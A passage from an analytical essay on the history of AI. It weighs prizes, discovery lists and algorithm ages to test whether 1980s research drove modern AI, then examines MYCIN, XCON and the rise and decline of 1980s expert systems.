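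| Turing 2024 | Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton | Learning from rewards | From the early 1980s |
| Nobel 2024 | Hopfield, Hinton | Hopfield network, Boltzmann machine | 1982–1985 |

Some of the dates are approximate. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Allen Newell* reproduces Newell and Simon's citation, which covers joint work "extending over twenty years", and ACM (2025) honoured Barto and Sutton for a series of papers "beginning in the 1980s". Counting each prize in the decade when its main work began gives three for the 1950s, one for the 1960s and four for the 1980s. No prize in the table is mainly for work begun in the 1970s or after 1989. This count is the best evidence for the ideas reading.

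A wider definition of AI gives a similar result. *A. M. Turing Award*, a list compiled by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) that ends in 2011, also includes Valiant (2010) and the British computer scientist Robin Milner (1991). Valiant's theory of learning dates from 1984, so the 1980s would have five prizes out of ten. The work named in Milner's citation, given in MacTutor's *Turing Award*, includes a programming language and a theory of programs that run at the same time. He did most of that work in the 1970s, and few people would now call it AI.

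The 2018 award also covers work from several decades. ACM credited Hinton with backpropagation and the Boltzmann machine, but also with his part in the 2012 ImageNet result. Much of the work it credited to Bengio, including a neural language model he published in 2000, dates from the 1990s and 2000s. Counting the whole award toward the 1980s therefore overstates that decade's share.

A bigger problem is that the winners waited decades. Pearl won 23 years after his book, Hinton won the Turing Award 32 years after the backpropagation paper, Sutton won 36 years after his paper on temporal differences, and Hopfield waited 42 years. If such lags are normal, prizes given by 2024 would mostly be for work published in 2001 or earlier. It is therefore too early to expect a Turing Award for the transformer, published in 2017, and the lack of awards for work from the 2010s is almost no evidence of how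 much progress that decade saw.

Comparing each decade's work at the same age is fairer, but still puts the 1980s at a disadvantage. Within twenty years of publication, work from the 1950s had earned three Turing Awards, while work from the 1980s had earned none. But the award was new when the field's founders won it, and computing had fewer established researchers competing for it. Fashion also mattered. Communications of the ACM describes a long drought of Turing Awards for AI that ended with Pearl's in 2011. A committee that passes over a field for decades can't easily make up for it later, because there is only one award a year for all of computing.

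Recognition can also be quick. Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold, whose successful version dates from 2020. The prize honoured a result in chemistry, so including it in the table would be a stretch, but it shows that a committee can act within four years when a system solves a problem that people outside AI already cared about.

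Barto and Sutton's Turing Award prompted journalists to credit 1980s research with later advances. The Decoder's *Algorithms from the 1980s power today's AI breakthroughs* said their early work enabled AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, and current models that reason at length before answering. According to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Congratulations to 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award Recipients*, the major practical advances came only in the past fifteen years, when researchers combined these methods with deep learning. The prize is therefore evidence of when the ideas appeared rather than when machines improved.

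### Lists of discoveries

Eight prizes are a small sample, and longer lists exist. One of the most detailed is BenchCouncil's *AI100*, which an organisation that develops benchmarks put out for comment in 2023. Its criteria were that a work be original or pioneering, that it contributed significantly to AI or a branch of it, and that people use or cite it widely. Despite the title, the list has 119 entries, many with more than one publication. Counting each entry by its earliest date gives:

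| Before 1960 | 1960s | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 13 | 17 | 14 | 47 | 3 |

The 1980s beat every earlier decade but come fourth overall, far behind the 2010s. On its face this refutes the ideas reading.

But much of the lead comes from BenchCouncil splitting recent work into many entries. Its list has seven entries for generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce pictures that another cannot tell from real ones. It has four for successive versions of R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs. Backpropagation has one entry, which BenchCouncil dates to a 1967 paper by Shun'ichi Amari, so it counts for the 1960s.

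If we merge every later variant with the method it came from, the 2010s fall from 47 entries to 16, the 1990s from 17 to 13, and the 1980s from 13 to 11. The image networks of the 2010s join LeCun's 1989 network, and language models such as BERT and GPT join the transformer. Object detection systems become one entry, as do adversarial networks. We treat word vectors, graph networks, decision trees and reinforcement learning the same way. Someone else would merge the entries a little differently, but the 1980s would come first only with very favourable choices.

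Merging also goes too far in places. It removes ResNet, an image network from 2015, as a variant of an older network, although ResNet introduced a way of connecting layers that nearly all large language models use. Ideas have no natural unit for counting, so any total depends partly on how the compiler separated one idea from another.

Even with perfect lines, a plain count gives every entry the same weight, so backpropagation counts as much as a program that turns sketches into photographs. As a result, Ross Girshick, who developed much of the R-CNN series, comes fourth in BenchCouncil's ranking of contributors with a score of 2.00, while Hinton comes sixth with 1.67.

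BenchCouncil supplies citation counts that could be used to weight the entries, but these favour recent work, because far more people now publish papers and authors stop citing a method once it is in every textbook. Six of the ten most cited publications on the list are from the 2010s, and none is from the 1980s. The 1986 backpropagation paper has 35,330 citations, slightly fewer than the 35,745 for the first R-CNN paper.

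Giving part of each entry's credit to the earlier methods it depends on would produce a very different ranking. More than 40 of the 47 entries for the 2010s are neural networks or methods for building and training them, and nearly all of these rely on backpropagation, which would therefore get a very large share of the credit. The 1980s might then come first, if backpropagation is dated to that decade.

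People who compile lists also choose entries knowing which methods succeeded. BenchCouncil's list has two entries for expert systems, from 1965 and 1978, and none from the 1980s, when companies rushed to buy them. The list favours methods that led to deep learning. If another approach replaces deep learning, compilers will add the earlier work that led to it, so the count of important ideas from the 1980s can change long after the decade.

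In 2018, the Median Group, a small research organisation, made a more ambitious list of what its researchers considered the major technical insights in the history of AI, with information about who discovered each one. A reply in the question thread *What were the biggest discoveries / innovations in AI and ML* describes the list as an attempt to include every conceptual breakthrough above a certain level of significance. *More Insight Timelines* describes it as a timeline of the insights required for current AI, going back to China's Han dynasty.

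A list of every breakthrough should include brilliant ideas that led nowhere, which a list of what current AI requires would leave out by definition. A list of requirements also has no natural starting point. Modern AI depends on linear algebra, and Han mathematicians solved systems of linear equations by a method close to the one students learn today. But if ancient mathematics counts, the question is no longer about which decade of AI research was best.

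The Median Group made its list for a forecasting model, which it later revised. The model assumes that AI progresses by accumulating insights, meaning advances in understanding that improve what machines can do without using more resources. The user guesses what percentage of the necessary insights people have already found, and the model estimates how long the rest will take to find.

A simplified calculation shows how much the remaining time depends on the guess. Suppose that insights have arrived at a steady rate for 70 years. If they are half of the total, the rest will take another 70 years. If they are 70 percent, the rest will take 30 years, and if they are 90 percent, about eight. The dated list gives the rate of discovery, but nobody has a good way to know the total number of insights.

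The model's definition of an insight helps test the ideas reading because it separates better understanding from bigger computers. The separation is imperfect, though, because more computing power can also help researchers recognise which ideas are good.

### How old the algorithms were

Another approach is to start with famous successes and work back to the methods behind them. The computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross did this in *Datasets Over Algorithms* (Edge, 2016) for six of the most publicised advances of the previous thirty years. He compared the ages of each system's main algorithm and main dataset.

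| Advance | Algorithm | Dataset | Lag after algorithm | Lag after dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | Spoken newspaper articles, 1991 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue beats the chess champion, 1997 | NegaScout search, 1983 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | Web and news text, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
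| IBM's Watson wins *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 8.6 million documents, 2010 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | ImageNet, 2010 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind plays Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | Collection of Atari games, 2013 | 23 | 2 |

The breakthroughs came on average about 18 years after their algorithms and under three years after their datasets. Wissner-Gross suggested that important published algorithms often go unused until someone has enough good data. Four of his six algorithms date from the 1980s. Q-learning is a fifth if dated to Watkins's 1989 thesis instead of the 1992 paper.

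Much of this apparently strong support for the 1980s comes from the timing of the successes, which happened between 1994 and 2015. If methods take 18 years to lead to a success, those successes should come from algorithms published between 1976 and 1997, and the 1980s are in the middle of that range. A list of successes from the 2020s would point to later methods. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and the first widely used programs that generate pictures from text came about seven years after the 2015 paper that introduced their main technique.

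Wissner-Gross also dated the two columns differently. He generally dated an algorithm to an early publication, even if the successful system used a much-changed variant, but he sometimes dated a dataset to its latest version. Watson's documents included Wikipedia, which began in 2001, but he used the date of a 2010 update. Dating that dataset to 2001 raises the average lag for data from 2.7 years to 4.2. If we also date GoogLeNet's method to AlexNet in 2012, and the Atari method to DeepMind's first deep version of Q-learning in 2013, the average lag for algorithms falls from 18 years to 11. The datasets are still more recent than the algorithms on average, but by much less.

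Some of the cases are weak for other reasons. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second on 480 specially designed chips, and its hardware probably mattered more than its collection of grandmaster games. The Atari collection was a set of games, and the program generated its own experience by playing them. All six cases are successes, so they can't show how often someone assembled a good dataset and no advance followed.

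Wissner-Gross thought the algorithms and hardware of the time might already be enough for machines to write long compositions, pass standardised examinations and perhaps pass the Turing test, if someone trained them on the right data. Within a decade, machines were passing examinations and writing at length, but they used the transformer, an architecture that Google's researchers published the year after his essay. It is uncertain whether an older network would have managed this with the same data, and nobody has run that experiment at full scale.

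### Dating the parts of a language model

Large language models are the systems people most often describe as old ideas on new computers. The table dates nine of their common ingredients, giving an early statement of each idea and then a version closer to the one in use now.

| Part | What it does | Early statement | Closer to current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Reduces the error in small steps | 1847 | 1951 |
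| Backpropagation | Finds the gradient for every weight | 1970 | 1986 |
| Word vectors | Represent words as lists of numbers | 1986 | 2000 |
| Mixture of experts | Runs only some parts of the network for each word | 1991 | 2017 |
| Attention | Gives more weight to the relevant words | 2014 | 2017 |
| Adam | Adapts the step size for each weight | 2014 | 2014 |
| Residual connections | Add a layer's input to its output | 2015 | 2015 |
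| Transformer | Builds the network around attention | 2017 | 2017 |
| Learning from human feedback | Adjusts answers to suit people's preferences | 2017 | 2022 |

Five of the nine parts date from 2014 or later, even by the early dates. One part in each column dates from the 1980s, word vectors in the first and backpropagation in the second. Choosing the date that most favours the 1980s for each part gives the decade two.

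Someone who thinks nothing essential is new could reply that the recent parts are refinements. Adam combines two older methods for choosing the size of each step. Learning from human feedback usually means training one network to predict which answers people prefer, then using methods descended from Barto and Sutton's to make the model produce more answers of that kind. Even the transformer is largely an arrangement of other parts on the list.

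So it matters which parts are essential. One test is whether anyone has managed without them. By that test, Adam is optional, since Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 in 2025 with a different optimiser. Mixture of experts is also optional, since Meta didn't use it in its Llama 3 models. GPT-3 could continue a text in 2020 without training from human feedback, though it made a poor assistant. Nobody has trained a competitive large language model without gradient descent and backpropagation.

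Residual connections are harder to dismiss. In a network of the 1986 kind, the S-shaped curve cuts the error signal to a quarter or less at each layer. Ignoring the weights, after ten layers the signal is at most 0.25¹⁰, or about a millionth of its original size. A residual connection changes a layer's output from f(x) to x + f(x). The slope is then 1 plus the slope of f, so the signal can pass back through a hundred layers without disappearing. Language models have dozens of layers and would be very hard to train without something similar.

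Attention also seems close to essential. For each word, the network compares one set of numbers with another set for every earlier word, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the information the words carry. This lets a model use a name from thousands of words back as easily as one from the previous sentence. Researchers have built language models without attention, but most of the strongest models still use at least some.

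The claim that nothing essential is new therefore looks wrong for language models. Attention and residual connections, two of the hardest parts to remove, date from 2014 and 2015. Both have precursors in the 1990s, and the claim could be defended by counting those as the same ideas. But by that standard, backpropagation would date from before the 1980s.

### Who gets the credit

Backpropagation has many possible inventors. Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, on how rounding errors build up in long calculations, described the backward pass for any calculation made of simple steps, but did not apply it to neural networks. Paul Werbos developed a similar method in his 1974 Harvard thesis on prediction in the behavioural sciences, and described its use for neural networks in the early 1980s. Others came close earlier, including engineers working on rocket and aircraft control around 1960. Hinton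 has said that press reports crediting him with the invention are wrong.

Schmidhuber has pressed these claims harder than anyone, in long histories with hundreds of references. He has also objected to the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize because, in his view, the laureates republished other people's methods without proper credit. For example, in 1972 Amari described a network much like Hopfield's. If the earliest publication gets the credit, the 1980s lose backpropagation and the Hopfield network, two of the decade's most famous results.

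Schmidhuber also traces attention, adversarial networks and residual connections to his own group's work in the early 1990s. Applying his rule consistently would move credit from the 1980s to the 1960s and 1970s, and from the 2010s to the 1990s. Many of the similarities he points to are real.

The earliest date is clearly the right one if the aim is to credit inventors. But the ideas reading is about influence on later work, and very few people who built neural networks in the 1990s had learned the method from Linnainmaa's Finnish thesis on rounding errors. Most had learned it, directly or through colleagues and textbooks, from Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. The history of neural networks would probably look much the same without Linnainmaa's thesis. The method might have spread more slowly if the 1986 paper hadn't been written, though the delay might have been short, since several groups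 were working on it by then.

This rule, which dates an idea to the work that later researchers built on, seems the best one for comparing decades. It dates backpropagation to the 1980s and residual connections to 2015. It dates attention to 2014 because the transformer's designers started from that year's work. The 1980s do better under this rule than under Schmidhuber's, but it still dates fewer of a language model's parts to the 1980s than to the 2010s.

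### Three dates for the same techniques

Even with an agreed list, the choice of date can change which decade leads. The next table gives three dates for each of seven techniques: when someone first stated the idea, when a publication made it popular, and when it first came into wide use. One of the seven, the rectified linear unit, replaces the S-shaped curve with a simple function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another, LSTM, is the type of network from Schmidhuber's group that Facebook used for translation.

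| Technique | First statement | Made popular | First wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical translation | 1949 | 1988–90 | 2006, Google's translation service |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1959 | 1988 | 2022, the training of ChatGPT |
| Hidden Markov models | Late 1960s | 1989 | 1990s, telephone services |
| Rectified linear unit | 1969 | 2011 | 2012, AlexNet and its successors |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 1996, machines that read cheques |
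| Word vectors | 1986 | 2013 | 2015, Google's search engine |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2014 | 2015, Google's voice search |

The leading decade depends on whether the same techniques are dated by when they were first stated, when they became popular, or when they came into wide use. The 1960s lead by first statement with two techniques, and no other decade has more than one. The 1980s lead by popularity with four, and the 2010s have three. The 2010s lead by wide use with three, and the 1990s have two.

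Some of the dates are debatable, particularly in the last column, where "wide" could mean thousands of users or hundreds of millions. The totals also depend on which techniques are included. Adding convolutional networks, with dates of 1980, 1989 and 1996, would put the 1980s level with the 1960s by first statement and the 1990s level with the 2010s by wide use. But it would also extend the 1980s' lead by date of popularity, to five techniques against the runner-up's three. The 1980s do best when we count the publications that persuaded other researchers to take up an idea, which is roughly what the prize committees rewarded.

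## What expert systems achieved and why they declined

Expert systems barely appear in today's lists of AI discoveries, but in the 1980s they were the part of AI that companies paid for. If AI progress was fast in that decade, machines should have quickly become more useful, and expert systems are the most likely place to see that improvement.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University built the first expert systems because he believed programs needed more knowledge of their subject rather than cleverer general reasoning. In 1965 his group began DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. DENDRAL worked out how a compound's atoms might be arranged, using its chemical formula and readings from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the fragments. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes DENDRAL as a combination of search techniques and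 direct programming in Lisp, a language suited to handling symbols.

MYCIN followed in the 1970s and recommended antibiotics for blood infections and later for meningitis. Feigenbaum's students then removed the medical rules and kept the part that did the reasoning, so that others could add rules for their own fields. In the 1980s companies sold many such programs, known as shells.

### Rules, chaining and certainty

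An expert system keeps its rules in a knowledge base, and a program called the inference engine applies them. Here are three invented rules of the kind MYCIN used:

1. If the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, the patient has meningitis (0.8).
2. If the patient has meningitis and has had headaches for at least a week, the cause is tuberculosis (0.5).
3. If the patient has meningitis and lives with someone who has tuberculosis, the cause is tuberculosis (0.6).

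The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

MYCIN used backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and looks for rules that would establish it. To find out whether the cause is tuberculosis, the program tries rule 2, which depends on whether the patient has meningitis. It doesn't know this yet, so it goes back to rule 1 and asks the doctor about fever and a stiff neck. If the doctor answers yes to every question, the calculation goes as follows:

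- Meningitis: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8
- Tuberculosis, from the headaches: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- Tuberculosis, from the contact: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- Tuberculosis, from both: 0.4 + 0.48 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.688

When a rule has several conditions, the program uses the lowest certainty among them, so the second and third lines start from 0.8. In the last line, the new evidence closes 48 percent of the gap between 0.4 and complete certainty.

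In forward chaining, the program instead starts with the facts it has, applies any rule whose conditions they meet, adds the conclusion to the facts, and repeats. This suits tasks such as design, which have too many possible results to test one by one. With either method, the program can show which rules it used, so a doctor who doubts the answer can check the reasoning.

The arithmetic of certainty factors was less sound. If a fourth rule pointed from meningitis to tuberculosis with a factor of 0.6, the total for tuberculosis would rise to 0.838, above the 0.8 for meningitis, even though tuberculous meningitis is a form of meningitis. This happens because the formula treats the three clues as independent when they all rest on the same uncertain diagnosis. Bayesian networks later removed this kind of error. The error did less harm in MYCIN than one might expect, because a small change in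 certainty often leaves the choice of drug the same.

### MYCIN against the Stanford doctors

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions with those of doctors. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN handled meningitis chose ten varied and difficult cases from a county hospital. Five Stanford infectious disease specialists, a research fellow, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the researchers used to run MYCIN. With MYCIN's prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, this gave ten sets to compare.

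Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. An earlier test of MYCIN had been hard to interpret, partly because the judges knew which answers came from the program. This time the researchers standardized the format of the prescriptions, randomized their order, and did not tell the judges that a computer had taken part. A prescription counted as acceptable if it matched the judge's own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

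| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Patients' own doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

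MYCIN came first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The researchers found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers as a group, which included the student, so that result doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. It seems to have been about as good as they were at this task. The judges also disagreed with each other. In one case, four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's answer unacceptable.

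MYCIN used fewer drugs than the patients' own doctors, who gave two or three in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. But the program worked from summaries that people had written after examining the patients, so the test covered choosing a treatment but not gathering evidence. Ten cases are also very few, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged.

MYCIN never went into routine use in hospitals. Yu and colleagues had left open what it would cost, who would be legally responsible for its advice, and whether doctors would accept it. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) notes that someone also had to update MYCIN's knowledge base whenever medical journals reported new uses or side effects of a drug. According to *Advanced Information Systems*, the rules that caused a wrong answer were hard to find, so researchers built a second expert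 system, TEIRESIAS, to help doctors correct MYCIN.

This is some of the strongest evidence that an expert system could match specialists, and it dates from 1979. To count as an advance, work in the 1980s would have to go further, such as by getting systems into everyday use.

### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known system in everyday use was XCON, originally called R1, at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC let customers choose the parts of their VAX computers, so nearly every order was different. A typical machine had about 90 components, and someone had to check that nothing was missing and decide where everything went. DEC had tried and failed to automate this with conventional software.

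John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978. XCON chained forward, applying rules whose conditions were already met. For example, when a terminal interface still needed a place and a suitable part of the machine had enough free slots, one rule made the program check for panel space next. If several rules applied, the program generally used the most specific. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible ways to continue at each. McDermott had expected the program to try arrangements and reject the bad ones, but the rules contained enough knowledge for it to choose correctly at each step.

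The number of rules changed quickly, as McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, recorded in 1981:

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Version that DEC tested |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten version |
| December 1980 | 850 | Version with added functions |

After the prototype, McDermott guessed that he had half the necessary knowledge, but he had a third of what the next version used, because the special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task. Adding rules one at a time had also left many redundant ones, and rewriting the program with fewer rules took about four months of work. The rules added in 1980 included about 100 to fill gaps that users had found and 250 for new functions, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room.

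DEC tested XCON in late 1979 by having six experts check its output for 50 recent orders. They spent eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the rest. XCON made 12 mistakes, ten of them in details that DEC's staff didn't normally work out in advance. McDermott and DEC corrected the program after every ten orders, which made the test easier than if they had left it unchanged.

Factory staff were less impressed with XCON. From May to December 1980, they reported problems with about 40 percent of orders, although people at DEC had expected XCON to get at least 90 percent right. The reports were spread fairly evenly over five causes, two of which were not XCON's fault: faulty input and misunderstandings by the person reporting. The other three, wrong component data, wrong rules and missing rules, affected about 24 percent of orders. If the 12 mistakes in the earlier test were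 all in different orders, the share of orders with mistakes was also 24 percent in that test. The test was therefore quite a good predictor of the factory results, and the managers had expected too much.

By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Six years earlier it had made errors in about a quarter of orders, so this would be a large gain, though the two figures may not define a mistake in the same way. People achieved it by writing more rules, until there were at least 2,500, rather than by finding a better method of reasoning.

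Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* put the savings at $25 million a year. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that DEC later claimed more than $40 million for XCON and a related system. The savings came from faster assembly and from giving away fewer parts to make up for mistakes. Nobody outside DEC seems to have audited the figures, and DEC had reason to publicise a high number because it sold computers to companies that wanted their own expert systems. Even the larger claim was only about a third of 1 percent of DEC's annual sales, which were over $12 billion by 1989.

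By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules. If each cost $150,000 a year, together they would have cost about $9 million a year, well below the savings DEC claimed. DEC could therefore afford XCON even if it had exaggerated those savings considerably. A company with a tenth of the orders would have saved about a tenth as much, but it would have needed many of the same rules.

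### How many systems there were, and how long they lasted

Companies kept many of their expert systems secret, so nobody has an accurate count. In *Expert systems*, Buchanan (1986) listed about sixty in field tests or routine use. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 in use, and 97 percent of the papers describing them had appeared since 1986. The two counts followed different rules, but use clearly grew fast in the second half of the 1980s. Trade surveys are weaker evidence. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now*, a newsletter report on 1989, relied largely on what vendors disclosed about themselves, and its editor called the method "less than scientific".

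Most expert systems were much smaller and simpler than XCON. An executive at the chemical company Du Pont said that it had seventy in routine use, and that a typical one took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. In Britain, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins surveyed business users for the government's Alvey research programme and found that the working systems were mostly simple. A later British survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found very little use of expert systems, much of it in routine roles.

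Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, took a 1987 catalogue of commercial expert systems and traced many of them by telephone to find out what had happened to them by 1992. About a third were still thriving, while most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Their owners rarely blamed poor technical performance or a failure to save money. More often, users had never accepted the system, its developers had left, the company's priorities had changed, or nobody had managed the move from building the system to maintaining it.

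The one-third survival rate that Gill found after five years would be easier to judge alongside the rate for ordinary business software of the same age, since companies replace that too. His catalogue also probably favoured successes, because companies like to publicise what works. When managers reported that the developers had left, the problem was technical as well as one of staffing if nobody else could understand the rules.

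Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, give more detail on eight systems that they and their colleagues at Nokia built between 1986 and 1990. One configured telephone exchanges, much as XCON configured computers, and handled several hundred deliveries before Nokia retired it around 1997 because the business it served had shrunk. Another used a few thousand rules to assess farm loans for a Finnish bank, and those rules proved hard to check and maintain. A third was meant to pass on experienced engineers' rules for designing radio circuits. Its prototype was easy to build, but the rules were hard to keep up to date. The graphical interface, where engineers made the decisions themselves, was the part that lasted.

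The researchers chose these eight systems because they had lasted or been widely used, so the sample is a poor guide to how often systems failed, but it does show how surviving systems changed. Five of the eight started in Lisp, and at least three of those moved to C or C++ on cheaper computers. Several also lost much of their automatic reasoning.

### The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing

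Governments expected far more than small business systems. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year Fifth Generation Computer Systems project in 1982. Its researchers planned to build multiprocessor computers that would carry out logical inferences directly, along with programs that could understand ordinary language. The ministry spent more than 50 billion yen, or roughly $400 million, on the project.

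The researchers built working machines with hundreds of processors and wrote an operating system for them in a logic programming language. But almost no one used the machines commercially. Ordinary processors had become much faster in the meantime, and few programmers outside the project wrote the kind of software the new machines ran well. In 1992 the project gave its software away.

It had a larger effect abroad, where it seemed to be a threat. Feigenbaum campaigned for American spending on expert systems, warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television manufacturing. In 1983 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. Part of the money went to microchips and parallel computers. The planned military uses included a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant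 for pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

According to Communications of the ACM, DARPA's Strategic Computing programme was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for wide use once hardware improved. Somers describes nearly the same assumption about neural networks, and in that case it proved correct after a quarter of a century. In most areas of Strategic Computing, it had not proved correct by the time the programme ended. Speech recognition did well, but DARPA gave up on its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing research toward numerical work on supercomputers. Research it had funded at Carnegie Mellon did help later self-driving cars.

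Although a decade may have been too short to test expert systems, as it was for neural networks, faster computers help a method that learns from data much more than one that depends on handwritten rules. A faster machine can apply existing rules more quickly, but people still have to write new ones.

In 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON) introduced a debate on an AI winter by describing a worst case. Within five years, the self-driving vehicles and the Fifth Generation project would fail, every start-up would close, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI. Much of this happened, though on a smaller scale. Japan ran the Fifth Generation project to the end, and some of the start-ups survived by selling something else.

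### The market for Lisp machines

The sharpest collapse was in hardware. Lisp programs do a lot of checking as they run, such as whether a value is a number or a list, and they regularly clear out memory they no longer need. This made them slow on the ordinary computers of 1980. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., two companies founded by people from MIT, sold workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market. A machine usually served a single user and could cost from tens of thousands of dollars to more than $100,000.

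By about 1987, general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could run Lisp about as fast as specialized Lisp machines, for much less money. They could also run customers' other software. Workstation makers sold many more machines and could spread the cost of designing each new processor across them, so Lisp machine makers could not keep up. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and Symbolics in 1993.

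This collapse mattered a great deal to the AI industry's finances because hardware made up so much of its sales. A 1985 market forecast put that year's AI sales at $719 million, about half of it for AI computers and only $74 million for expert systems. Losing the hardware business could make AI seem to be dying even if as many companies were using expert systems as before.

### Why expert systems declined

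One explanation is that expert systems were brittle, meaning they failed badly outside the range of their rules. Lenat gave the example of a medical program that might diagnose measles if someone described a rusty car to it. In another case, the rules in Nokia's cable-design program could not generate enough of the cable types customers wanted, and the program made it awkward to correct its designs by hand.

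Brittleness limited how many jobs expert systems could do and probably kept the market small. It explains less well why companies abandoned systems that already worked. Gill found that technical performance was rarely the reason, and XCON became very accurate once it had enough rules.

The cost of obtaining and maintaining those rules explains more of the decline. Someone had to interview specialists, whose time was expensive, and turn their answers into rules. The specialists often didn't know what the program was missing until it made a mistake. The rules also had to be updated when a company's products changed. Communications of the ACM notes the irony that companies bought software to replace experts and then had to hire new experts to maintain it, at a time when the boom had driven up their wages. Several of Gill's managerial reasons can be read as examples of this problem, especially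 the loss of developers and the difficult move to maintenance.

Cheap general-purpose computers are the main explanation for the end of Lisp machines, but they should have helped expert systems by making them cheaper to run. Most British companies already used personal computers, and D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins cite a consultant's finding that specialised workstations had made very little impact there. Lost sales of AI computers can't explain the disappointing market either. The 1985 forecast put the market at $4.2 billion in 1990, including $1.6 billion for AI computers, and would still have left $2.7 billion without them. Gill reports that a predicted $4 billion market turned out to be about a tenth of that size, or roughly $400 million.

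That gap between forecast and sales is the best evidence that people oversold expert systems. Some observers were sceptical at the time. Chang (1983), in a report for business clients of the consultancy Butler Cox, called the technique primitive and predicted that it would not revolutionise data processing within five years. INPUT (1985), a market research firm, cited Ada Lovelace's remark that people tend to overrate new inventions at first and then undervalue them, and expected the same of AI. Overselling explains why investors and governments withdrew so suddenly, but it can't fully explain the decline, because a company that was saving money with an expert system had no reason to switch it off when the forecasts proved wrong.

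Part of the apparent decline of expert systems was their absorption into ordinary software. IntelliCorp, one of the leading sellers of expert-system tools, moved into object-oriented programming, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. The British product Crystal, once an "expert system building tool", became a "rule-based fourth-generation language". SAP and Oracle later built rule engines into their products, which businesses still use to set prices or approve loans. Counting mentions of "expert systems" misses these changes and so exaggerates the decline.

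But absorption doesn't explain why so many of the systems in Gill's catalogue had fallen out of use by 1992, and a successful technology didn't have to lose its name. Communications of the ACM compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as a bold research idea and reached the market through start-ups at about the same time. Databases became standard in nearly every large company, and Oracle, the best-known of the start-ups, became one of the world's most successful businesses. A company could use the same database software for almost any kind of record, but if it bought an expert system shell, it had to supply the knowledge itself.

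The cost of knowledge therefore seems the most important of these explanations. It helps explain why expert systems were brittle, because each unusual case needed another rule that somebody had to pay for. It also fits the systems that survived, which tended either to do a very valuable task, as at DEC, or to have few enough rules for one person to manage. Cheap computers and inflated forecasts made the crash more sudden, but expert systems would probably have stayed a modest business even without those two factors.

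### How fast the field was moving

Expert systems spread quickly. XCON went into regular use in January 1980, and according to Time it was for several years the only commercial system by which companies could judge the technology. By the end of the decade there were hundreds. If progress means people outside the laboratory using AI at work, the 1980s saw far more of it than the 1970s.

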